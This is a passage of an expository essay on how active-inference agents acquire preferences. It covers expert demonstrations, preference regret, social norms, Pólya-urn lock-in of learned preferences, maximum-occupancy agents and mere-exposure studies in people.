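The researchers first showed how strongly an expectation can drive behaviour by itself. They gave an agent a model in which its state moves along a Lorenz attractor, a looping path that never exactly repeats. In the real environment, the agent's state would have decayed to zero without action. But the agent's expectations about its motion were extremely precise, with a standard deviation of 0.00034, so it acted to make them true and stayed close to the path even when an outside force pushed it. The path had no benefit for the agent, which followed it only because the researchers had written it into the model.

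Their main test was the mountain-car problem, in which a car has to park halfway up the side of a valley but its engine is too weak to climb there directly. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* (2012) explains that the car has to move away from its target first, climbing the opposite slope to gain momentum. In the version used in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (2011), the bottom of the valley is at position −0.5 and the parking place is at 1. At position 0, the slope pushes back with a force of 1, which is the most the engine can produce.

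The 2009 agent learned to expect the motion the researchers wanted in a controlled environment where the car already moved that way. They then put the agent in the ordinary valley, where the car would move that way only if the agent made it. The agent used the engine to fulfil its expectations and so solved the task.

Friston and colleagues emphasise that they did not need the notion of reward, value or utility, but they did need a distribution of desired states, which they chose themselves. The agent acquired this goal through the environment in which it learned. The modellers gave the 2011 agent its goal more explicitly, as a cost function, and it found the parking place almost immediately.

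### Learning a preference from an expert

Controlled environments are hard to set up outside simulations, but recordings of a competent performer are often available. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) used such recordings to replace the hand-written preference. They wanted to fix a weakness of the usual approach, which gives the agent the same preference at every moment, typically a normal distribution centred on the goal.

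The mountain car shows the weakness. Using the positions from the 2011 version, suppose the preference has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At the bottom of the valley, the car is 1.5 units from the goal and the penalty is 4.5 nats. If it backs up the opposite slope to −1, the penalty rises to 8 nats. The task requires the car to back up, but the agent will accept the extra 3.5 nats per time step only if it plans far enough ahead to see the benefit.

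Shin and colleagues instead train a neural network on pairs of successive observations from the expert, 5,000 pairs in their experiments. The network learns how probable each next observation is, given the current observation $o_t$, when the expert is in control. This distribution, $\tilde p(o_{t+1}|o_t)$, becomes the agent's preference. For example, if the expert's car is rolling backwards from the bottom and keeps doing so nine times in ten, the agent prefers continuing to roll backwards over not continuing by a factor of 9, or 2.2 nats. The method requires a record of the expert's observations but not of its actions.

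Meanwhile, the agent learns a model of the task from its own attempts and from the expert's recordings. It then gives each step a score:

$$R_t = \underbrace{\ln \tilde p(o_{t+1}|o_t)}_{\text{learned preference}} + \underbrace{\ln \frac{q(s_{t+1}|o_{t+1})}{p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}}_{\text{epistemic value}}$$

The first term is high when the agent observes what the expert would probably have observed next. The second compares the agent's belief about its state after the observation with what it predicted beforehand, given the action $a_t$. Finally, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, estimates the total score that will follow from each action, so the agent doesn't have to compare every possible plan. Shin and colleagues show that this total corresponds to negative expected free energy.

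Shin and colleagues tested the method on the mountain car, on balancing a pole on a cart, and on swinging up a two-part pendulum, averaging each result over 50 runs. On the mountain car, agents with the hand-written preference learned very little, while those with the expert's preference learned the task. On the cart and pole, agents with the hand-written preference learned more slowly. The researchers could not compare the two on the pendulum because they found no clear way to write a preference for it. Epistemic value made no significant difference on any of the tasks. The paper numbers these conditions differently in its text and its table, which makes the comparisons less reliable, even with 50 runs per result.

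Behavioural cloning, which trains a network to reproduce the expert's actions directly, performed almost the same as the learned preference on the mountain car task and better on the cart and pole. The learned preference outperformed maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a reward function from behaviour, on both tasks. These results show that an agent can acquire a usable preference from an expert, but they give little reason to think that such an agent performs better than one that copies the expert's actions.

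### Learning from five demonstrations

Direct copying is known to work poorly when demonstrations are scarce, because a small mistake takes the robot into a situation the expert never encountered, where it makes a larger mistake, and the errors build up. Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy Under Limited Demonstration Data Through Preference Regret*, gave their agents only five demonstrations of each task and looked for a way to prevent this build-up.

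Their agent learns to predict what will happen if it takes certain actions, and also which states it would pass through on the way to success. The second prediction serves as its preference. The agent trains it only on successful episodes, which at first are the demonstrations and later include its own successes. Because the same goal may have several good routes, the model keeps several candidate paths and weights them according to the goal. Pepper, the image-based agent, instead counts all its own experiences, including episodes that went badly.

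The agent then predicts a task reward for each forecast, $r^o$ for the path it expects to follow and $r^p$ for the preferred one. The difference is the preference regret, which it subtracts from its reward:

$$R = r^o - (r^p - r^o) + \alpha H$$

The last term, in which $H$ is the entropy of the predicted states, slightly favours uncertain situations, with $\alpha$ set to about 0.0003. If the agent predicts a reward of 0.4 for its own path and 0.9 for the preferred one, the regret is 0.5 and its score is about −0.1. If it finds a path that also earns 0.9, the regret is zero and the score is 0.9. When a demonstration is poor, the regret can be negative. If the preferred path earns 0.3 and the agent's own path 0.6, the regret is −0.3 and raises the score to 0.9, so the agent has no reason to copy the demonstration.

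It is less clear how much the regret itself contributes. The formula simplifies to $2r^o - r^p + \alpha H$. When the agent compares two plans against the same preferred path, it subtracts the same $r^p$ from both, so this term cannot change which plan ranks higher. The preferred path can still guide the agent, because the network that chooses actions receives the preferred state as an input. That network also incurs a penalty when its actions differ from the expert's.

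Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on 32 simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer and moving a kettle, with four trials of a million steps for each. The average success rate over the last 100 episodes was at least 94 per cent on 24 tasks. Averaged over all 32, it was about 88 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for behavioural cloning combined with DreamerV3, a strong reinforcement-learning program. The system did worst at inserting a peg from the side, with 8 per cent, and at a football task, with 30 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues think the ball takes up too few pixels for the model to follow it.

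They also trained two real robot arms for 125 episodes each. The system picked up a block in 89 per cent of attempts, compared with 81 per cent for the best alternative. It reached a target in 34 per cent of attempts, compared with 29 per cent, but the standard deviations were 11 points over four trials, so the reaching result does not show that either system is better. All these comparisons are between complete systems, so they cannot show whether preference regret in particular caused the difference.

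Some of the demonstrations for the real robots were deliberately flawed, for instance with the arm shaking before it picked up the block. An agent that only matched the expert's frequencies would have learned to prefer shaking. The agents of Nguyen and colleagues could improve on the demonstrations because they also received a reward for completing the task, which identified the goal of the demonstrations.

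### Social norms as shared expectations

*Regimes of Expectations* (Constant, Ramstead and colleagues, 2019) uses active inference to explain how people come to behave as their community expects, even though they seldom get a reward signal that shows which of their neighbours' habits matter. A "regime of expectations" is a cultural group's characteristic set of expectations about the world, including preferences and values. Members learn it by attending to what others treat as important, and especially to people the group trusts or admires.

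Constant and colleagues add deontic value to an action's epistemic value and its fit with the agent's preferences. Deontic value depends on what a typical member of the group would do in the same situation. In their example, a pedestrian faces a red light at four in the morning with nobody around. Working out what everybody else would expect of her would take a great deal of reasoning, since their expectations depend partly on hers. She can skip that reasoning because the light indicates what people do there.

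In this account, people's behaviour also produces the cues that guide it. Suppose the woman from the cabin arrives at an inn and sees a row of boots inside the door. She concludes that guests take off their boots and adds hers to the row, which makes the rule more obvious to the next guest. Constant and colleagues describe this as the environment "learning" from its inhabitants, and argue that this process can preserve habits across generations.

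The evidence for the account is mostly indirect. Constant and colleagues draw on earlier research into imitation and conformity, including an experiment in which listening to a speaker with supposed healing powers reduced frontal brain activity in religious Christians. This result may show deference to a trusted person, but it does not show that the listeners adopted the speaker's preferences. Constant and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to verify that people rely on others' judgement even when they reason alone.

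Later work has used the idea more than tested it. *Neurophysiological correlates of interpersonal discrepancy and social adjustment* (2024), which reports an experiment on pairs of people making decisions, cites regimes of expectations as one explanation of conformity. It notes that people tend to converge on each other's behaviour without instruction or reward, which other theories of conformity also predict. *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* (2024) is also theoretical, and extends the mathematics to groups whose members align their expectations about the near future through dialogue.

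The account does not establish whether a norm changes what a person prefers. Psychologists distinguish informative conformity, in which people follow others because others may know something, from normative conformity, in which they want to avoid standing out. The woman at the inn might take the boots as a sign that the floor is easily damaged, which would change only her beliefs. She might already dislike standing out and learn from the row of boots how to avoid it. Or she might come to prefer a house without boots indoors. Only this last change would lead her to take off her boots in her own cabin, with no guests and no row of boots by the door. Even there, an observer could mistake a habit for a preference.

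Deontic value belongs to actions, so it can influence behavior without changing which outcomes a person prefers. But Constant and colleagues say that people also learn preferences from their group. An experiment would have to separate these two influences, for example by removing the cue and making the usual action lead to a different result.

### Whose goals the agent acquires

Copying passes a goal from one agent to another but doesn't explain where the goal first came from. Shin and colleagues took their expert recordings from trained reinforcement-learning agents, which had learned from reward functions that people wrote for the three tasks. The new agent's preference therefore came indirectly from those people. A norm may have passed through many more people, but the first person to follow it cannot have copied it. Constant and colleagues attribute the readiness to learn from others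 to evolved biases, so selection may account for the tendency to copy as well as for some of the first goals.

Copying can still explain why an agent has one preference and not another, and it avoids a problem with learning from one's own outcomes. The counting rule treats outcomes as evidence of a preference, but a beginner on the frozen lake did not yet have one. An expert at fetching the Frisbee already has that goal and can achieve it, so a beginner who counted the expert's outcomes would learn to prefer the Frisbee. The same rule produced hole-seekers when agents counted their own outcomes, but here the expert's goals have already determined which outcomes are frequent.

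An expert's outcomes include some that the expert did not choose. Suppose an apprentice follows the innkeeper home on 20 evenings and it rains on 18 of them. A preference copied from those evenings favours rain over dry weather by 9 to 1, although the innkeeper would much rather stay dry. To correct this, the apprentice would have to compare the innkeeper with somebody who walks about aimlessly. It rains just as often on both of them, but only the innkeeper reaches the same house every evening, so the apprentice can infer a preference for the house but not for the rain.

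The method of Shin and colleagues does not make this comparison. The omission hardly matters for their three tasks, because the observations describe only the device that the expert is controlling. It could matter a great deal in a village, where a child who sees everyone eat turnips all winter may conclude that turnips are what one eats, when her neighbours eat them because nothing else keeps until spring.

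## Why learned preferences drift toward what is frequent

An agent that learns its preferences by counting its own outcomes also helps cause those outcomes. Each outcome raises a count, the counts set the agent's preferences, the preferences influence its next plan, and the plan tends to produce the same outcome again. Through this loop, agents that started with no preference between a hole and a Frisbee came to seek holes. The loop's strength depends on how an agent turns counts into choices, and probability theory has a simple model for working this out.

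### Pólya's urn

An urn contains one red ball and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, the mathematician George Pólya introduced the model to study, among other things, the spread of infectious disease.

A counting agent can behave exactly like this urn. Suppose red stands for the hole and black for the Frisbee, and both start with a count of 1. Suppose also that the agent knows where both are, has nothing left to learn about the lake, and makes one observation per episode. A plan that is certain to bring outcome $k$ has an expected free energy of $-\ln C_k$, where $C_k$ is that outcome's preferred probability. A softmax over the negative expected free energies gives $C_k$, so the agent chooses each outcome in proportion to its count.

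The probability of visiting the hole twice and then the Frisbee is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. If the Frisbee comes first, the probability is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The order doesn't affect the probability, and three different orders contain two visits to the hole, so the probability of two hole visits in three episodes is 1/4. The probabilities of none, one and three are also 1/4. After $n$ episodes, every number of hole visits from 0 to $n$ has the same probability, $1/(n+1)$.

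As the episodes accumulate, the hole's share of the visits settles at a limit that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so an agent is as likely to end up choosing the hole 90 to 100 per cent of the time as 40 to 50 per cent. Early luck strongly influences the result. If the first visit is to the hole, the hole has a 75 per cent chance of ending up with more than half of all visits. If the first three visits are all to the hole, the chance is 94 per cent. Once each outcome has a count of 50, another visit to the hole raises its chance of a long-run majority only from 50 to 54 per cent.

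Under proportional choice, the share does not drift on average. An agent with counts of 3 for the hole and 1 for the Frisbee has a hole share of 0.75. Its next visit raises that share to 0.8 with probability 0.75 or lowers it to 0.6 with probability 0.25, so the expected share is still 0.75. Such a process is a martingale, and *Vertex-reinforced random walk on Z visits finitely many states* explains that this property allows the limit to be random. The paper also notes that Arthur used urns of this kind to explain patterns in firms' market shares, where a small early lead can have lasting effects.

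### From an arbitrary share to a single winner

When the agent chooses outcomes in proportion to their counts, its preferences are arbitrary but rarely extreme, and it never entirely gives up either outcome. The drift begins when each choice determines more than one observation. In the frozen-lake model, the agent keeps separate counts for each time step and adds up the scores. If an outcome lasts for $m$ steps, the agent therefore chooses it in proportion to its count raised to the power $m$.

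Even a small $m$ makes a large difference. Suppose each outcome lasts two steps and the agent has visited the hole once. The odds on its next choice are 4 to 1 in favour of the hole, rising to 9 to 1 and then 16 to 1 if it keeps going there. Multiplying the probabilities of an unbroken run of holes gives a 54 per cent chance that the agent never goes to the Frisbee. With proportional choice, the same product shrinks to zero, so the agent is certain to try the Frisbee eventually.

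On the frozen lake, where the outcome lasts 12 steps, the agent has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of ever trying the outcome it did not reach first. It behaves almost exactly like an agent that always picks the outcome with the highest count and so always returns to the first outcome it reached.

That extreme is an idealisation. A softmax always gives the less preferred plan some probability. The calculation also assumes that the agent correctly predicts where its actions lead, and it leaves out epistemic value, which can make an agent go somewhere it does not yet prefer while it still has something to learn there.

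### Three ways for an outcome to become frequent

An outcome can be frequent because the agent chose it, because the environment allowed few alternatives, or because the modeller defined its category broadly. Suppose the woman from the cabin spends 100 days at an inn and eats porridge on 90 of them and bread on 10. If we ignore her starting counts, she learns to prefer porridge by 9 to 1, or 2.2 nats.

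Those counts are good evidence of her taste if the inn offered both foods every day, but if it had bread on only ten days, they reflect what the kitchen had available. An absorbing state such as the hole, which the agent cannot leave, is the extreme case of an outcome forced by the environment.

The counts also depend on how the modeller defines porridge. If the woman distinguished nine kinds and ate each on ten days, each kind would have the same count as bread. When she knew which kind the cook was making, she would no longer prefer that kind to bread. If she could not predict the kind, the spread of her predictions would match the spread of her preferences, and porridge would keep its full advantage. Her preference for porridge would then depend on how finely she classified food and how well she knew the cook's plans, even though she had eaten the same meals. The four tile categories in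 the Pepper experiments caused a similar problem, because one of them, neutral, covered much of the map.

A comparison with aimless behaviour would show the apprentice that the innkeeper does not seek rain, and the same comparison works for the woman's own record. If both foods were on offer every day, random choice would have given her porridge half the time, so eating it on 90 days shows that she likes it. If bread was available on only ten days, random choice would have given her porridge on at least 90 days, so eating it on 90 does not show that she likes it.

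The correction works only for an agent that already has preferences. An agent that starts out indifferent chooses at random, apart from its curiosity, so its outcomes match the comparison and it learns no preference from them. This correctly reflects its initial indifference but leaves it with no goals.

### When the usual plan has no risk

Learning preferences from frequency also changes how an agent evaluates its present situation, because it changes risk, the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes. If an agent follows the same plan for a long time and counts the outcomes, its preferences approach the frequencies it has experienced. An accurate model predicts those same frequencies for the plan, so the two distributions become equal and the plan's risk falls to zero, whatever its outcomes are.

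Suppose the woman moves to a damp inn where she is cold nine nights in ten. Guests at the inn across the road are warm nine nights in ten. She starts with a count of 1 for cold and 9 for warm, so her initial preference matches what the other inn offers.

| Nights in the damp inn | Counts for cold and warm | Risk of staying (nats) | Risk of moving (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 9 | 1.76 | 0 |
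| 10 | 10 and 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 90 | 82 and 18 | 0.03 | 1.24 |
| 990 | 892 and 108 | 0.0003 | 1.69 |

After ten nights she is indifferent between the inns, and after ninety she would rather stay. She still knows that she is cold and can predict accurately that she would be warm across the road, but there is no longer a discrepancy between what she gets and what she wants.

That discrepancy was the only sign in the model that something was wrong. Stephan and colleagues' theory of fatigue relies on the same kind of signal, because the alarm they propose is chronic surprise relative to fixed beliefs about the body. If those beliefs adjusted to whatever the body usually did, the surprise would fade and the alarm would stop while the cause remained. A risk of zero could therefore mean either that an agent has achieved its original preferences or that its preferences have shifted to match its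 current situation.

The problem is even harder to escape when outcomes are unambiguous. Expected free energy is risk plus ambiguity, and neither can be negative, so no plan can score lower than one for which both are zero. The only exception is an agent that is also uncertain about its model's parameters, because it can subtract the information that a new plan would give it about them.

### Ways to weaken the loop

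Epistemic value can lead the woman to leave the damp inn, but she may still return. Suppose that after ninety nights a third inn opens, and she thinks it equally likely to be always warm or always cold. She would learn which after one night there, gaining 0.69 nats of information. The expected free energy of trying the new inn is 0.26 nats, against 0.35 for staying at the damp one, so she narrowly prefers to try it. If she finds it warm, she has nothing more to learn there. Warmth now carries a penalty of 1.67 nats, so she goes back to the damp inn.

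Sajid and colleagues' frozen-lake agents also explored at first and then went straight to the hole. Curiosity can keep an agent recording a variety of outcomes for longer, but it fades as the agent learns, while a preference for a repeated outcome grows each time that outcome recurs.

A changing environment can interrupt the repetition, as it may have done for the Pepper agents on the changing lakes, but only if the change affects what the agent counts. The agents that settled on grey walls did so even though the floor kept changing.

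Even when a change in circumstances alters the counts, preferences still follow frequency. If the damp inn burned down after ninety nights and the woman had to move across the road, her counts for warm and cold would be equal again after another 80 nights. She would then come to prefer warmth because it had become more frequent. If she had moved from the warm inn to the damp one, the same process would have worked against her by leading her to prefer cold.

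Forgetting makes such reversals faster, and Sajid and colleagues compare it to sleep, in which the brain may remove redundant connections. Their five agents with short-term preferences kept exploring. But forgetting can also cause lock-in, as a variant of Pólya's urn shows. Suppose each draw copies a random ball from the last ten draws and everything older disappears, including the starting balls. Eventually all ten will be the same colour, and the other colour can never return. Pólya's original urn avoids this lock-in. If the two starting balls always stay in the urn, both colours remain possible and neither can take over permanently. An agent that forgets its experience therefore needs to keep its starting counts to avoid lock-in.

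Large starting counts are another remedy. For an urn that starts with $w$ white and $b$ black balls and gains $\Delta$ balls after each draw, *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) gives the distribution of the long-run share of white balls, $L$:

$$L \sim \text{Beta}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta},\frac{b}{\Delta}\right)$$

With one ball of each colour and $\Delta = 1$, this is the uniform distribution, whose standard deviation is 0.29. With 100 of each colour, the standard deviation is 0.035, so the final share is usually between 43 and 57 per cent. Only the ratio of the starting counts to the increment matters. In Pepper, starting counts of 1 with a learning rate of 0.01 would therefore have the same effect as starting counts of 100 with a learning rate of 1.

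However, the formula applies to proportional choice. When each outcome lasts 12 steps, a small imbalance between the shares grows, on average, with the eleventh power of the total count. If an agent starts with 100 counts for each outcome, such an imbalance would double in about 13 episodes. Large starting counts would delay the agent's commitment but not prevent it.

Unequal starting counts can protect a particular preference for longer. If the woman had arrived at the damp inn with counts of 100 for cold and 900 for warm, she would have taken 1,000 nights to become indifferent instead of ten. That might be long enough for most purposes. But to do better than her own experience, those counts would have to come from outside it, from either selection or a designer.

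A fixed component goes further, because experience cannot change it. Its effect depends on how the modeller combines it with the learned part. Suppose a fixed preference favours warmth by 9 to 1, and the modeller adds its logarithm to that of a learned preference over the same variable. If the woman starts with learned counts of 1 and is cold every night, the learned part outweighs the fixed part after nine nights, and its advantage keeps growing. If the modeller instead averages the two probabilities, the combined preference for cold can never exceed 0.55. She would still come to prefer cold, but by at most 0.2 nats.

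Kim and colleagues assign fixed and learned preferences to different variables, so the two do not conflict directly and learning affects only the preference over harmless sensations. They classify the learned part as a familiarity-based motivation and epistemic value as a novelty-based one, so their formula favors both repeating old sensations and seeking new ones. This arrangement best protects the fixed variables, although a strong enough learned preference can still outweigh the fixed ones, and the simulations did not test the fixed part.

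### An agent with no preferences

Another response is to give up preferences. Under the maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to keep its future as varied as possible and does not favour any outcome. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to agents that cannot observe everything relevant about their world, and compares it with active inference.

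The agent measures variety by the entropy of its actions. The value of being in an observable state $s$ with belief $b$ is

$$V(s,b) = \ln \sum_a \exp\!\Big[\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s',b')\,|\,s,b,a\big]\Big]$$

where $a$ is an action, $s'$ and $b'$ are the next state and belief, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of 0.99. The full version can also reward unpredictable changes of state, but the simulations left that term out. An agent that could choose freely among five actions forever would gain $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats, at each step, and its total value would be about 161. Death has a value of zero because a dead agent has no more choices to make. The agent therefore avoids starving without any preference for food or for life.

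The simulated world was a grid of 25 squares with food sources in two opposite corners. An agent could store up to 30 units of energy. It lost one unit at each step and gained 15 from a meal. At each step, a full source had a 20 per cent chance of becoming empty and an empty one had the same chance of refilling. The agent could tell whether a source had food only by standing on it.

The maximum occupancy agent travelled between the sources when it had plenty of energy. Below about 15 units of energy, its behaviour became more predictable and it headed for food. The active inference agent had a fixed preference that gave zero energy a very low probability and treated all other states alike. Its inverse temperature, a separate parameter, controlled how consistently the agent followed its best plan.

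At the highest setting, the active inference agent lived longest, averaging 4,883 steps, and spent 99.8 per cent of its time on one food source. At the lowest setting, it explored most of the grid but lived for only 539 steps on average. For a fair comparison, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote picked the setting at which its lifespan was closest to the maximum occupancy agent's.

| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference, similar lifespan |
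|---|---|---|
| Trips between food sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26 per cent | 41 per cent |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42 per cent | 22 per cent |

The active inference agent travelled between the sources less often than the maximum occupancy agent at every setting. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that agents following their principle both survive and explore, whereas active inference agents trade one for the other.

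Neither agent learned any preferences, so the result is not evidence about learned preferences. The active inference agent stayed near food because it could eat there and the food squares were the only places with informative observations. An observer might have mistaken its 99.8 per cent for a strong learned preference for one corner. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect such an agent to explore more widely in a richer world, where uncertainty is spread over many places.

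Maximum occupancy removes the loop, since an agent with no preference counts cannot come to prefer what is frequent. But nobody can give such an agent a goal, such as fetching the Frisbee, except by changing what leaves it with more choices. Its behaviour also depends on how the modeller lists those choices. In the grid, a dead agent's only action is to stay. If an agent in the hole on the frozen lake could still choose among four moves that had no effect, its actions would have as much entropy as before. Under the simulated version of the principle, it would then have no reason to avoid the hole.

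### Whether achievable outcomes keep an agent viable

Defenders of preference learning can reply, as Sajid and colleagues do, that drift toward frequent outcomes is often useful because achievable outcomes are the ones that keep an agent viable. The Pepper paper similarly describes predictable states as "necessary for survival". An animal that goes lame would waste its strength by still chasing fast prey, and it might live longer if it came to prefer slower prey that it could catch.

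Defenders of this approach accept that the preferences an agent learns may look strange to an observer. Sajid and colleagues say that learned preferences can conflict with objective goals, and give kleptomania as an example.

Critics can draw on the social theorist Jon Elster's account of adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster argued that people often stop wanting what they cannot have, without noticing why. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less. Because of adaptive preferences, a society that judges its arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants can mistake deprivation for success. The woman in the damp inn has the same problem, because her risk falls to zero although her room is still cold.

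The counting rule is in one respect worse than the fox's reasoning. The fox rejects grapes that are out of reach, but a counting agent comes to disfavour anything it has seldom experienced, including things it could easily have. For example, a hole-seeking agent could have reached the Frisbee in the same number of moves, and the woman could have crossed the road. Defenders appeal to what is achievable, but the counts record only what the agent has already experienced, which may be a small and accidental part of what it could achieve.

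Having survived an outcome many times is some evidence that it is safe, but weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a villager has eaten nothing but turnips for 1,000 days. With 95 per cent confidence, this rules out only a daily risk of death above about 0.3 per cent. A risk just below that would still kill about two-thirds of people on this diet within a year. The villager's record is also biased, because she could only consult it if she had survived everything in it.

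An outside observer could do better by comparing deaths among villagers who ate only turnips with deaths among those who ate a varied diet. This would show which diet was more viable without relying on anyone's preferences. A villager could learn the same fact by watching her neighbours. It would change her beliefs about turnips, but it would lead her to change her diet only if she already preferred living to dying.

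Mylonas and Moreno-Bote had to choose a penalty for reaching zero energy. When they left that preference out by setting the penalty to zero, active inference agents at all but the higher inverse temperatures rated being nearly dead above being well fed, so planning favoured starvation. A penalty of about 1,382 matched the agents' stated preference and produced long-lived agents that explored very little. They used 100 in the main comparison, which corresponds to giving death a preferred probability of 0.37. The agents' survival therefore depended on a number that the researchers supplied and no agent could revise. In the maximum occupancy agent, the corresponding assumption is that death leaves only one action.

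An observer can judge viability without a learned standard, but an agent that acts on that judgement needs a preference that its own count of past outcomes cannot change. Selection over many generations may have shaped this preference, or a designer may have chosen it from experience with earlier machines. It only has to be independent of the outcomes it is used to judge.

A preference for survival would leave much of Elster's objection unanswered. If the damp inn were unpleasant but not dangerous, that preference would give the woman no reason to leave. To want to leave, she would need a preference for warmth that ninety cold nights had not changed.

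## Whether people and animals come to prefer what is familiar

If people and animals learned their preferences by counting outcomes, exposure to something would be enough to make them prefer it, and more exposure would make them prefer it more. Psychologists have tested both claims for decades. They were not testing active inference, and most measured how much people said they liked something, which is not quite the same as a prior preference. Still, their results can help us choose between four models: a fixed preference, a count, a count combined with epistemic value, and a fixed part plus a learned part.

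### Invented words and yearbook photographs

The social psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that perceiving something repeatedly is enough to improve a person's attitude towards it. In the best-known test of this idea, reported in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968), he showed 72 people invented seven-letter words and had them pronounce each one. Each person saw two of the words once, two twice, two 5 times, two 10 times and two 25 times. Zajonc then told them that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether each of these words, and two they had never seen, meant something bad or good. Different groups saw different words most often, so the pleasant sound of particular words could not by itself explain any preference for the frequent ones.

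In two further experiments, people only looked at each item for about two seconds. One used characters resembling Chinese, and the other used yearbook photographs of men. The participants rated how much they might like each man.

| Material | Average rating if never seen | Average rating after 25 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words | 2.56 | 3.61 |
| Characters | 2.67 | 3.78 |
| Photographs | 2.79 | 3.61 |

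Ratings rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of exposures, as the counting rule predicts. If every count starts at 1, an agent prefers an outcome it has met $n$ times to one it has never met by $\ln(n+1)$, which is 1.8 nats after 5 exposures, 2.4 after 10 and 3.3 after 25. The experimenter decided what everyone saw, so people could not have met something more often because they already preferred it. That explanation is hard to rule out outside the laboratory. For seven vegetables, Zajonc found a rank correlation of 0.96 between how much American farms produced and how much students liked them, but farmers may grow more of what people already like.

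Zajonc's own explanation does not require preferences to change. He suggested that unfamiliar things arouse fear, which fades if nothing bad happens. Suppose a person starts with one count for "harmful" and one for "harmless". Her estimate of the danger falls from 50 per cent to 14 per cent after five harmless encounters, 8 per cent after ten and 4 per cent after 25. If an agent had a fixed preference for staying unharmed, its liking for the thing would also grow quickly at first and more slowly later. The shape of the curve therefore cannot easily distinguish this model from one in which preferences are learned by counting exposures.

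In a fourth experiment, Zajonc recorded skin conductance, a measure of arousal, while people looked at the invented words. Their reactions shrank with repetition and levelled off after seven or eight exposures. This supports his explanation, but if fading fear were the only cause, liking should also have levelled off at about that point.

*Exposure and Affect* (Bornstein, 1989) is a meta-analysis of the next 20 years of experiments. The average correlation between exposure and liking was 0.26, so exposure accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in liking. The size of the effect depended on factors such as the type and complexity of the stimulus, the length of each exposure and the age of the participants, most of which a simple count of exposures leaves out.

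More recent results are mixed. In *Exposure Is Not Enough*, repeated exposure made faces seem more pleasant when people consciously saw them, with a large effect of 0.86 standard deviations, but had no detectable effect when the experimenters kept people from consciously seeing them. A counting agent can count only what it observes, so this null result is not evidence against the model. The results of *Prior brief meditation reduces distractor inhibition during cognitive interference* are harder to reconcile with any model that predicts an effect. People who had just meditated preferred faces they had seen before, but the control group rated old and new faces almost identically, at 4.27 and 4.30.

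### Ten tastes of artichoke

Food is a more demanding test because children have to eat it. *How Infants and Young Children Learn About Food* describes a Danish trial in which Hausner and colleagues offered artichoke purée ten times to 104 children aged 22 to 38 months. One group received it plain, another sweetened, and a third with extra calories. The plain group was eating more by the fifth serving. Its intake of plain purée also rose more than that of the other groups, both immediately after the ten servings and six months later. The group given extra calories showed no increase.

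If children came to want artichoke only because it satisfied a fixed preference for energy, the energy-rich version should have worked best. The trial's results fit better with a preference learned by counting how often the food has been eaten. They also fit a fixed preference for avoiding harm, since eating plain purée ten times is good evidence that it is safe.

Wider evidence supports this. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of strategies to increase vegetable consumption* covers 30 articles and 4,017 preschool children. Programmes with repeated tasting had larger pooled effects than those without it, and children ate more as the number of tastings rose. According to *Developing Healthy Food Preferences in Preschool Children Through Taste Exposure*, a child usually needs eight to ten tastings. A more recent review for the US Department of Agriculture, covering studies published up to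 May 2023, found moderate evidence that repeated exposure to a fruit or vegetable in ways other than tasting, whether or not children also taste it, makes those aged two to six more willing to try it.

Some studies without an unexposed group may overstate the effect of exposure on liking. In *See &amp; Eat!*, parents read their children an e-book about one vegetable, and the children's average liking for it rose from 0.65 to 1.55. Their liking for a vegetable that was not in the book rose by a similar amount, from 0.67 to 1.67, so the first increase alone would have made the book look more effective than it was.

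Repeated tasting does not always make children like a food. Of the seven studies of repeated exposure in *A Systematic Review of Methods for Increasing Vegetable Consumption in Early Childhood*, only one gave inconsistent results. Children in that study came to like cauliflower but not Brussels sprouts, and the researchers suggested that exposure may not overcome extreme bitterness. This looks like a learned preference alongside a fixed aversion, though a single vegetable is weak evidence.

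### When more exposure stops helping

If liking depends on a count of past exposures, it should never fall with further exposure, because the count can only grow. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, estimated 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking rises and then falls. They inferred this from a positive slope and a negative quadratic term. However, fitting a quadratic to a logarithmic curve, which never turns down, would give the same two signs, so the signs alone do not prove that liking eventually falls.

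Other experiments show more directly that liking can fall with repeated exposure. Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner played people pieces of music different numbers of times. When participants listened with only part of their attention, they liked a piece more the more often they had heard it. When they listened closely to the most realistic music, their liking rose at first and then declined.

Adding epistemic value to a preference learned by counting does not make liking rise and then fall with repetition, even though someone who knows a piece by heart has little left to learn from it. Novelty shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the counts, so most of it disappears in the first few exposures, while the learned preference keeps growing. Suppose an unheard piece offers 5 nats of novelty. The sum of novelty and learned preference is then 5 nats before the first hearing, 2.6 after four hearings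 and 3.5 after 25. If novelty starts at only 0.5 nats, the sum rises from the first hearing onwards. To make liking rise and then fall, a modeller has to add something that grows with repetition, such as boredom.

In *When twice is better than once*, people liked repeated items more if other items had come in between, but not if the repetition was immediate. Bayesian counting ignores the order of observations, so two exposures should have the same effect in both cases, unless the agent treats an immediate repetition as part of the same observation.

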